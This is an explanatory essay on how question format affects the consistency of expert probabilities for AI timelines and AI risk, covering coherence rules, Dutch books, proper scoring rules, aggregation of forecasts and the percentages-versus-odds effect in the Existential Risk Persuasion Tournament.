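# How Question Format Affects the Consistency of Expert Probabilities for Long-Range Technology Risks

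## What experts are asked, and why consistency matters

Expert elicitation is a planned way to get probabilities or quantities from people who know a subject. Analysts use it when there are too few records to calculate a frequency. This is often the case for new technology such as human-level artificial intelligence, which has no past occurrences to count. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported an early survey of this kind, run in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. A decade later, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047.

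The 2047 figure combines answers to two versions of the question. Grace and colleagues gave a randomly chosen half of the respondents a set of years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for years. The two groups should therefore have held much the same beliefs, yet the point at which the chance reached 50% was 34 years away for the first group and 17 years away for the second. A difference caused by a question's form rather than its content is called a format effect. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version, but a person who gave both answers would have. Their probabilities would lack coherence, or internal consistency, because they would break the rules of probability.

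### Probabilities, horizons and curves

A probability that AI will overtake people at work is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects the event. It can't refer to a long run of trials, as "50%" can for a coin, because the event will happen at most once. In terms of bets, someone whose probability is 0.3 regards 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

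A bet is worthless unless both sides can tell whether the event happened by a set date, called the horizon. The example used throughout is AI that outperforms people at nearly all work, a phrase too loose to bet on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a tighter version, which the institute put to its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). The system must be on commercial sale, cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run, and beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Grace and colleagues use a different definition, which requires unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not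 anyone adopts them. If two experts both answer "2050", one to each definition, their answers don't show agreement because they are about different events.

The institute asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. This is a metaprediction question, one about what a future panel will say. It gives everyone a way to settle the answer, but it mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about panelists.

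The median expert answered 80%. The institute then asked for the year, on the assumption that the event does happen before 2100. That makes the second answer a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. The rule that links the two is short:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Here A is "it happens before 2100" and B is "it happens by a certain year". The median expert's conditional answers were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 gives the unconditional probability.

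| By the year | If it happens before 2100 | With no condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The even-chance year moves from 2050 to the late 2050s. This is easy to miss because the heading over these results in the institute's summary gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without the condition.

The right-hand column gives a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the event has happened by each year. The curve can rise or stay flat but never fall, because whatever has happened by 2039 has also happened by 2065. It need not reach 100%, since the event may never happen. The year in which it crosses 50% is the expert's median year. An expert whose curve levels off at 40% has no median year, and can only truthfully answer "never" when asked for one.

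"Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group when all the answers are ranked, and this depends heavily on who is in the group. The respondents to a survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* had a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task, two decades before the institute's panel, though on a different definition. Multiplying group medians can also give a different result from the median of the experts' own products. For example, three experts might give A the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and give B, if A happens, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. If each expert is consistent, their probabilities for A and B together are 0.18, 0.05 and 0.45. The median of these is 0.18, but the medians for A and for B if A happens are both 0.5, and their product is 0.25. So the right-hand column above is an approximation, and a mismatch between published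 medians does not prove that any expert was inconsistent.

### The formats

Seven formats cover most of what elicitors do. In the sample questions, "the system" is AI that outperforms people at nearly all work.

| Format | What the expert supplies | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | One probability | How likely is it that the system will exist before 2100? |
| Fixed-year question | A probability for a given year | How likely is it that the system will exist by 2040? |
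| Fixed-probability question | A year for a given probability | By what year is there a 50% chance that the system exists? |
| Multi-horizon design | Several probabilities for one event | How likely is it by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100? |
| Conditional question | A probability or quantity under an assumption | If AI progress is slow until 2030, how likely is the system by 2050? |
| Chain of steps | Probabilities to multiply | How likely is it that by 2050 AI outperforms professionals at non-physical work? If so, that it is cheap enough to use? If both, that a company sells it? |
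| Backcasting | A history, and then probabilities for the events in it | Suppose it is 2050 and the system is in wide use. What happened on the way there? |

The first two rows overlap, because a direct estimate with a horizon can have the same wording as a fixed-year question. The direct estimate is used as the whole answer, while the answer to a fixed-year question is used as one point on a curve. AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys by Grace and colleagues, calls the second and third rows the "fixed-years" and "fixed-probabilities" framings.

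Conditional questions can also ask for quantities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts expect 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Turning these figures into an unconditional forecast of deaths requires probabilities for the two rates of progress.

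All seven formats draw on the same beliefs, so an expert's answers to one constrain the answers to the others. An expert who gives the three steps in the chain probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 implies a probability of about 65% for the system by 2050. If the same expert said 40% when asked directly, they must revise at least one of these numbers to be consistent.

### Accuracy has to wait

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens, so it can't be scored until outcomes are known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve, while questions that resolve quickly are of debatable relevance. Some forecasters expect a shorter wait for AI milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now think that an AI able to replace a company's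 human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, many timeline forecasts can be scored early, but a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 can't be scored before then unless the catastrophe happens.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. An expert who gave an event a 20% chance is not proved wrong when it happens, since such events happen one time in five. Scoring accuracy requires many similar forecasts with known outcomes, and the arrival of human-level AI will provide only one outcome. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, note that the field has no resolved forecasts of the event itself and that skill on short, well-specified questions may not transfer to it. Human extinction is an even harder case, because no one would be alive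 to score the forecasts if it happened.

For Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a researcher at the grant-making foundation looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and learned little from them. Many were too vague to judge. One from 1964, for example, predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would come into use between 1972 and 1988 but did not define "reliable". Most forecasts had no stated degree of confidence. Few could be compared with a simple baseline, such as extending the trend, so the researcher could not tell whether a correct forecast had been hard to make.

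An expert's probabilities can be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. If an expert gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2040 and a 25% chance by 2050, the answers are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Formal tests apply the same idea to conditional probabilities and chains of steps.

An inconsistent set of probabilities must contain at least one number that has to change, but a consistent set can still be completely wrong. If one expert gives 1%, 3% and 5% for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and another gives 40%, 80% and 95%, both sets are consistent, but they cannot both be close to the truth. Someone who is certain, for no reason, that the system will arrive in March 2031 can also be consistent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that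 both superforecasters and AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, an error that a consistency check would not detect. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accordingly treat logical coherence and empirical accuracy as separate benchmarks.

### Whether the numbers should inform policy

If nobody can check the accuracy of a long-range probability for decades, it is fair to ask whether it belongs in a policy debate. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that it does not. They object on political grounds, because they think a government that imposes burdens on people, for instance by restricting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that a sceptic could follow. They accept forecasting as research and, in principle, assigning probabilities to unique events.

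Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability estimate. Induction works from past cases, as when an insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, but extinction through AI has no similar cases. Deduction works from a theory. It succeeds for asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and can use physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to cause extinction. No comparable theory exists for loss of control over AI. The third way is subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guessing. They cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, where AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median estimate for extinction through AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more,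 and a quarter of the superforecasters gave close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't stand in for a justification when probabilities are very small. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below a floor ε, here 1%. The floor changes G's forecasts on only a fraction ε of the questions. On those, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) and ε² under the Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome). Averaged over all questions, the advantage shrinks to order ε² and ε³ respectively. Luck moves an average score over N questions by about √(0.1/N). F's advantage therefore shows only when N reaches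 the order of 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million questions) under the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score.

Those totals depend heavily on the assumption that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel, because their scores would differ only where the floor applies. With everything else unchanged, roughly a hundred thousand shared questions would give F a 95% chance of finishing ahead under either score, and only the thousand or so with true probabilities below 1% would separate the two. A tournament with a thousand questions about rare events would be very large but conceivable. The harder problem is the one Narayanan and Kapoor started with, that skill at judging unlikely coups and floods might not be evidence of skill at judging AI risks.

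They also suspect the probabilities are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. And under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a forecast of zero is unlimited if the event occurs, which encourages unsure forecasters to answer toward the upper end of their range.

The usual reply is that policy rests on such probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, made this argument in general terms, not in response to the essay, in an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Legislators who hold a hearing on AI risk already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they seldom say how large. Writing the number down lets others dispute it. Karger compares such numbers to the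 surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison only partly holds, because inflation forecasts can be checked every year, unlike forecasts of long-range risks. Karger also concedes that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities well.

A later project provides a better argument for the reply. It brought together 22 people in two groups, one concerned about AI and one sceptical. The concerned group put the probability of AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Yet both groups gave about a 90% probability that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, they gave 40% and 30% respectively. Much of the 250-fold disagreement was therefore about timing, which would have been hard to learn if the groups had described the risks only in words.

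Narayanan and Kapoor rely on an unstated probability themselves. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence which policies raise it. They answer objections like this by saying that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit freedom. That is a defensible rule for making decisions when in doubt, but it doesn't help estimate the risk.

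The two sides disagree less about the running event than about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and object mainly to how the milestones are defined. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% probability to human-machine parity before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that figure but think it means little, because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams.

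Sarma and colleagues take a middle position. They advise officials to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners do when nobody can agree how likely a contingency is, and to favour measures that work in many of those scenarios. They add that an official who is given only a probability of 20% learns little about whether a given action would change it. To judge that, the official needs at least two conditional probabilities, one with the policy and one without it. The difference between them may be a few percentage points, and a format effect as large as the one Grace and colleagues found would obscure it.

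## How to test a set of probabilities for consistency

An elicitor can test an expert's answers for consistency using only the answers and the logical links between the questions. For questions about AI, six rules cover most of the checks. In the table, "the system" again means AI that outperforms people at nearly all work, and the last column gives answers that break each rule.

| Rule | Formula | Answers that break it |
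|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% that the system exists by 2050, and 50% that it doesn't |
| Later horizon | P(by 2040) ≤ P(by 2050) | 45% by 2040, and 40% by 2050 |
| Separate parts | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if A and B can't both happen | 30% that the system first appears by 2035, 35% that it first appears between 2035 and 2050, and 50% that it appears by 2050 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and P(A and B) ≤ P(B) | 10% that a company sells the system by 2040, and 15% that a company sells it by then and unemployment doubles |
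| Product | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 50% that the system exists by 2050, 20% that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 if so, and 4% for both |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | 50% that the system exists by 2050, 20% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 if so, 2% if not, and 15% overall |

Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that the system is developed, a 20% chance of a catastrophe if it is, and a 2% chance if it isn't. The product rule gives 10% for both events (half of 20%), so an answer of 4% is too low. The total probability rule adds half of 2% to give 11% for a catastrophe overall, so an answer of 15% is too high. An elicitor can catch some violations of the total probability rule without knowing P(A), the probability that the system is developed, because the overall probability is a weighted average of the two conditional ones and must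 lie between them. For example, answers of 20% with the system, 2% without it and 25% overall are inconsistent whatever the value of P(A).

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten rules of this kind. One sets a lower limit for conjunctions. If A has a probability of 80% and B of 70%, the probability of both must be at least 50%. Another requires two wordings of the same question to get the same answer.

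The rules apply only if the wording makes the link between the questions exact. The rule for later horizons holds for a system's first appearance but not for its use, because governments could ban the system between 2040 and 2050. An expert can therefore give "in use in 2050" a lower probability than "in use in 2040" without contradiction. Questions that divide up the possible outcomes are especially easy to word incorrectly. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write related questions and a language-model judge to check them. The judge rejected 35 of 404 attempts to divide the outcomes into parts that cover everything without overlap, but only one of 1,581 negations.

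### Bets that lose whatever happens

Checking answers in pairs can miss a contradiction. If an expert gives each of three rival companies a 40% chance of being the first to build the system, any two of these add up to 80%, which is possible, but all three add up to 120%, which is not. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed a single criterion that covers every case. It treats each probability as the price, in dollars, at which the expert would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The probabilities are coherent if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees the expert a loss. A combination that does is called a Dutch book.

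The table's example of separate parts shows how a Dutch book works. The expert says 30% by 2035, 35% between 2035 and 2050, and 50% by 2050. A bettor sells the expert the first two tickets for 30 and 35 cents, and buys the third from the expert for 50 cents. That leaves the bettor 15 cents ahead. If the system appears by 2050, the bettor collects $1 on the third ticket and pays out $1 on one of the others. If it doesn't, no ticket pays anything, so the expert loses 15 cents either way.

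De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if some full assignment of probabilities to all the possible outcomes would produce it. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that, because of the "if and only if", answers that pass this test can't fail any other test of coherence applied to them.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the criterion into a score, which is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked. They count the stake as the face value of the tickets. In the example the bettor trades three $1 tickets, so the score is 15 cents divided by $3, or 0.05. In general, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the expert's probabilities, let b₁, b₂ and so on be the bettor's stakes (negative for tickets sold), and let each x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

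score = the maximum, over stakes with |b₁| + |b₂| + … ≤ 1, of the minimum, over possible outcomes, of b₁(x₁ − p₁) + b₂(x₂ − p₂) + …

A computer can solve this quickly as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

The score also equals the smallest limit on the change to any single answer that still lets the expert make the whole set coherent. In the example, the parts exceed the whole by 15 percentage points. The expert can close the gap by lowering each part by 5 points and raising the whole by 5, but can't close it if every change is smaller than 5 points. To see how this limit restricts the bettor's profit, suppose some coherent set lies within 5 points of every answer. Someone who held those coherent probabilities would expect the bettor to gain at most 5 cents per dollar staked. A guaranteed profit can't be larger than an expected one, so the guaranteed profit is at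 most 0.05. Andrews and Sarkar use a theorem from game theory to show that the bettor can always guarantee a profit equal to the smallest such limit, so the two definitions agree.

Conditional questions need a ticket that the seller refunds if the condition fails. In the table's product example, the expert's prices are 50 cents for the system, 20 cents for a catastrophe if the system exists, and 4 cents for both. A bettor can buy the 4-cent ticket, sell the 20-cent one and sell a fifth of the 50-cent one. The bettor then gains 6 cents in every outcome, which matches the 6-point gap between the 10% that the product rule requires and the 4% that the expert gave. Andrews and Sarkar define their score only for unconditional probabilities, but Paleka and colleagues include refundable bets in theirs.

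A score in percentage points suits probabilities in the middle of the scale better than very small ones. An expert who gives human extinction a 2% chance by 2050 and 1% by 2100 scores 0.005, the same as one who gives another event 50% and 49% for the same dates, even though the first expert's answers differ by a factor of two. Paleka and colleagues have a better measure for very small risks, in which the bettor trades against a market maker whose payments follow the logarithmic score. On that measure, the contradiction about extinction is about 17 times as large as the other.

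### A better score in every outcome

Few experts will ever bet on their answers, and those who refuse can't lose money through incoherence. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) give a reason for coherence that depends only on accuracy. They prove that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set gets a better total score in every possible outcome. No other set scores better than a coherent set in every possible outcome.

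The running example illustrates the theorem. Its least-squares repair, the coherent set with the smallest sum of squared changes to the expert's answers, is 25%, 30% and 55%. The table shows the summed squared error for both the expert's answers and the repair, where lower is better. For instance, if the system appears by 2035, the ideal answers are 1, 0 and 1, so the expert's error is 0.7² + 0.35² + 0.5² = 0.8625.

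| What happens | Expert: 30%, 35%, 50% | Repaired: 25%, 30%, 55% |
|---|---|---|
| The system appears by 2035 | 0.8625 | 0.8550 |
| It appears between 2035 and 2050 | 0.7625 | 0.7550 |
| It doesn't appear by 2050 | 0.4625 | 0.4550 |

The repaired answers do better by 0.0075 in every row, which is the sum of the three squared changes, 3 × 0.05². To see why, treat the three answers as a point in space. The points whose first two coordinates add up to the third form a plane, which contains every possible outcome, written as three zeros and ones. The expert's point lies off the plane, and the repaired point is the closest point on it. These two points and any outcome form a right-angled triangle, whose longest side runs from the expert's point to the outcome. By Pythagoras' theorem, the repair therefore reduces the squared distance to the outcome by the squared distance between the expert's point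 and the repaired point. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, state the general version, in which the repair gains at least this much. The gain can be larger in some outcomes when a rule sets only an upper or lower limit, as the rule for later horizons does.

The theorem holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which people expect their best score if they report what they believe. Squared error is proper. Someone who believes 60% expects an error of 0.24 if they say 60%, and 0.2425 if they say 65%. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, because the same person could lower their expected error from 0.48 to 0.47 by saying 65%.

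The scoring rule determines which coherent set has the guarantee. For the logarithmic score, the method Hess and Levine describe gives about 25.5%, 30.1% and 55.6%. The least-squares repair has no guarantee under that score, and would do slightly worse than the expert's own answers if the system appeared by 2035.

The guarantee is also modest. In the example, the repair reduces the error by less than 2%, far less than better knowledge of AI could. The guarantee doesn't extend to other coherent sets either. An expert who says 2%, 3% and 95% is coherent, but if the system appears by 2035, their error is 1.86, more than twice that of the incoherent expert. And the repair improves the total error but not necessarily each answer, because the arithmetic shows that something is wrong but not which answer. Suppose the best probabilities on the available evidence were 15%, 35% and 50%. Then two of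 the expert's original answers were exactly right, and the repair makes both wrong while moving the third only a third of the way to its correct value. Yuan and colleagues make the same point with an election forecast.

### Whose contradiction is it?

De Finetti's criterion applies to one person's beliefs at one time. If in March an expert gives an event a 40% chance of happening by 2040, and in June, after reading about a failed project, gives it a 30% chance by 2050, the expert has changed their mind rather than contradicted themselves. Andrews similarly advises testing a language model's answers within a single role rather than comparing them across roles.

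When different people answer each version of a question, as in the survey by Grace and colleagues, a mismatch can reveal a format effect but not how many respondents would have contradicted themselves if they had answered both.

*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) describes the best-known experiment on conjunctions, in which psychologists faced the same problem. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a fictional woman, Linda, as outspoken and concerned with social justice. They asked two groups to rank statements about her by probability. One group's list included the statement that she was a bank teller, and the other's included the statement that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. On average the longer statement ranked higher, although it can't be more probable. To find out how many individuals made this error, Tversky and Kahneman had to show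 both statements to the same people. In some versions more than 80% ranked the conjunction higher, though later experiments with tighter controls generally found 50% or less.

Averages can make a mostly coherent group look incoherent, or hide the fact that most of its members are incoherent. Suppose nine experts give the system a 20% chance by 2040, and give 15% to the system together with mass unemployment. A tenth gives 10% and 90%. The averages are 19% for the system and 22.5% for the conjunction, so the group appears to break the conjunction rule although only one member did. If nine experts instead give 20% and 25%, and the tenth gives 90% and 10%, the averages are 27% and 23.5%. The group then appears to follow the rule although nine of its ten members broke it.

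A mismatch can also come from the way an analyst combines the answers. Medians can fail the sum rule just as they can fail the product rule. Here are three coherent experts:

| | By 2035 | Between 2035 and 2050 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Expert 2 | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Expert 3 | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 70% |

The medians for the parts add up to 40%, but the median for the whole is 70%. The medians have an incoherence score of 0.10, twice that of the expert who contradicted themselves, even though no one in this example made a mistake.

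Some of the rules do hold for medians. If every expert's probability for 2050 is at least as high as their probability for 2040, the median for 2050 will be at least as high as the median for 2040. So if the same experts answer both questions and the median is lower for the later year, at least one of them has broken the rule.

Plain averages are safer than medians, because the average of coherent sets is itself coherent. This holds only if everyone answers the same questions. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give a counterexample with three judges who each skip a question. Alice gives event p 75% and event q 20%. Bob gives p 60% and both events 40%. Chris gives q 0% and both events 0%. Each judge is coherent, but the averages are 10% for q and 20% for both events, which is inconsistent because both events can't be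 more likely than q alone. Surveys that let people skip questions, or that give each respondent a random selection, can produce the same inconsistency.

Geometric averages, which multiply the probabilities and take a root, can be inconsistent even when every expert answers every question. If one expert gives the two periods 10% and 40% and another gives them 40% and 10%, both give 50% for the whole. The geometric average is 20% for each period, which adds up to 40%, but 50% for the whole. Plain averaging has a different fault, and no formula avoids both. With plain averaging, combining the experts' probabilities and then updating on new data gives a different answer from updating each expert's probabilities before combining them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) discusses both faults.

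These faults matter to an official who has to plan with the group's combined probabilities, because one person would then be using 40% for one decision and 70% for another. Some statisticians object that the faults don't matter, because combined probabilities are nobody's beliefs and needn't be consistent in the way one person's should be. That is a fair defence of the experts, but not a reason for the official to ignore the faults.

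### Noise and bias

A person who answers the same question twice often gives slightly different numbers, and this random variation, or noise, is enough to produce contradictions. Suppose an expert's settled view is 30% by 2040 and 32% by 2050, but each answer is off by a random amount, typically 5 points. About four times in ten, the 2050 answer will be lower than the 2040 answer. If the settled views were 30% and 50%, this would almost never happen. A reversal between two close answers is therefore weak evidence of a misunderstanding.

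It is tempting to conclude that noise averages out and that any contradiction left after averaging must be bias, a consistent push in one direction. Costello and Watts show that this is wrong. In their model, a person judges how probable an event is by recalling past instances and counting those in which it happened, and misreads each instance with a small probability d. Misreadings are equally likely in both directions. But when an event is rare, there are many more non-occurrences to misread as occurrences than the other way round. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

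(1 − 2d) × P + d

On average, estimates are too high for probabilities below 50%, correct for probabilities of 50%, and too low for probabilities above 50%. For example, if d is 5%, the average estimate for an event with a probability of 1% is 5.9%.

Under the same formula, if someone estimates n separate parts and also the whole, the estimates for the parts add up to (n − 1) × d more than the estimate for the whole, on average. So the expert whose two parts exceeded the whole by 15 points could be reasoning correctly from a memory with d at 15%. In that case, averaging many repeats of the expert's answers would not close the gap.

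Some combinations of questions cancel this effect. For any two events,

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

The equation has two terms on each side, so the distortions from this kind of noise cancel and the two sides should be equal on average. A consistent difference would point to another kind of bias. Costello and Watts tested this with questions about Irish weather, such as the chance that a random day is cloudy, cold, both, or either. In their first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of events, and in 49% of cases they rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Yet the two sides of the equation differed by an average of only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, with 66 students, combinations with one uncancelled term were off by about 25 points on average and those with two by about 51, close to the one-to-two ratio the model predicts.

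These results strongly support the model, although the two balanced combinations in the second experiment missed zero by about 4 points in opposite directions. Costello and Watts report an average of almost exactly zero because they pool the two. The numbers may not carry over to AI. People have no memories of human-level AI to count, as they do of cloudy days. Students answering dozens of quick questions are probably noisier than experts who have time to think. The model also leaves out conditional probabilities, which many AI questions ask for.

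Other explanations predict some of the same patterns. Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that naming the parts of an event draws attention to ways it could happen, and so raises the total. That is a true bias, but unlike the noise model, it doesn't explain why people's answers for an event and its complement add up to 100% on average. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, describe a rival model called the Bayesian Sampler, in which people combine a few remembered or imagined cases with a prior expectation each time they make a judgment. The elicitor rarely needs to choose between these theories, but it matters in practice that a gap between parts and whole can persist without any faulty reasoning about AI.

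An elicitor can still estimate the noise by asking some questions twice. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) does this with an AI model that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, then calculates how large a violation a coherent respondent with the same repeat noise would show. It counts only larger violations against the model. It also averages the violations with their signs, because a positive average means that the model gives too much total probability to "yes" across a question and its negation. Human experts remember their earlier answers, so an elicitor should repeat questions to them days later or in different words.

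Rounding is easier to allow for. In the weather experiments, about 55% of answers were rounded to a multiple of five. Rounding to the nearest five moves an answer by at most 2.5 points, so on its own it can't produce an incoherence score above 0.025. The expert in the running example scored 0.05, so rounding to fives can't fully explain the score.

### The score depends on the questions

If the elicitor had asked that expert only about 2035 and 2050, the answers would have been 30% and 50%, and the score would have been zero. The expert would still have said 35% if asked about the period in between, so the contradiction already existed, but only the third question revealed it. Andrews and Sarkar note that adding questions can raise the score but never lower it, provided that the existing answers stay the same. This is because a bettor can always ignore the new tickets. In their tests, language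 models scored worse once the questions included combinations of events.

The score also depends on how many parts the elicitor divides an outcome into. A 15-point gap between the whole and the sum of its parts gives a score of 0.05 with two parts but 0.025 with five, because the correction is spread over three answers in the first case and six in the second. Answers near 0% or 100% also leave little room for violations of the complement rule, so a panel of very confident experts can look more coherent than a panel of unsure ones.

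Scores from two panels are therefore comparable only if both panels answered the same questions. Ranking formats by raw score would likewise favour the format with the fewest questions. A single direct estimate is always coherent, so an expert who gives only that scores zero for inconsistency, however confused they are. A multi-horizon design or a chain of steps gives the expert more chances to be inconsistent.

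## Asking for one probability directly

The simplest way to learn an expert's probability is to ask for it in a single question. The elicitor then doesn't have to multiply the probabilities of separate steps or fit a curve. Because a direct estimate takes so little effort, it is the natural baseline for the other formats, which take more of the experts' time and are worth using only if they produce better answers.

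To give a direct estimate, an expert needs a clearly defined event, a time horizon, and a scale for the answer, such as percentages or odds. The scale may have produced the largest format effect described below.

The format's main weakness is that a single estimate can hide carelessness, because there is no other estimate for it to contradict. A participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recalled that some others had given an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. If the organisers had asked only about 2050, a careless answer would have looked the same as a considered one. To test whether direct estimates depend on the form of the question, researchers therefore have to vary something that shouldn't matter and see whether the answers change.

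### Percentages or odds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, worked through 59 questions about threats to humanity. They forecast alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. For the long-range questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

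Some of the superforecasters' median answers about AI were very small. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event | By 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 0.01% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.0001% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, higher than the chance they gave AI, but thought nuclear weapons about ten times less likely than AI to cause extinction. The ranking of the two risks therefore depends on which outcome an elicitor asks about.

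The figure for extinction by 2030 is one in a million. Few people can intuitively distinguish that from one in ten thousand, and both are awkward to write as percentages. The institute tested how much the scale matters in a linked experiment on members of the public. When asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, they gave a median of 5%. When asked for it as "1 in X", beside examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, they gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

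The experiment switched from percentages to odds and added examples at the same time, and either change could have caused most of the drop. Odds make tiny probabilities easy to express, whereas someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 5% or 1% only because smaller percentages don't come to mind. The examples suggest that the answer belongs among rare events. Separating the two effects would require two more versions of the question, one using percentages with the examples and one using odds without them.

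It is also unclear which answer is closer to what the respondents believed. The superforecasters' figures fall between the public's two answers. Their 0.38% for extinction through AI by 2100 is about a thirteenth of the public's percentage answer, while their one in a million for 2030 alone is 15 times the public's odds answer for 2100. The public's answers were far from the superforecasters' on both scales, though even a close match wouldn't prove that an answer was sincere.

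Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, cites the experiment as proof that wording can change answers enormously. One of the institute's researchers replied that it reveals a problem with measuring low probabilities rather than a general effect of phrasing. The arithmetic partly supports the reply. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000 but by only 5 percentage points, and a probability of 40% could not even triple. The choice between percentages and odds probably matters much less for events that experts consider fairly likely, such as human-level AI by 2100. For extinction, it could determine whether a government treats the risk as serious or negligible.

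The experiment tested the public and not the tournament's experts or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities and may be harder to sway. But they had reference points too. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts: four of 5%, one of 1 in 10, one of "0 to 10%" and one of 0.05%. The AI experts' median of 3% for extinction by 2100 was close to the most common figure. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others hadn't wanted to go above 10% because they saw it as the most pessimistic respectable answer. The list can't fully explain the forecasts, though, since the superforecasters had the same material and gave about an eighth of the experts' figure.

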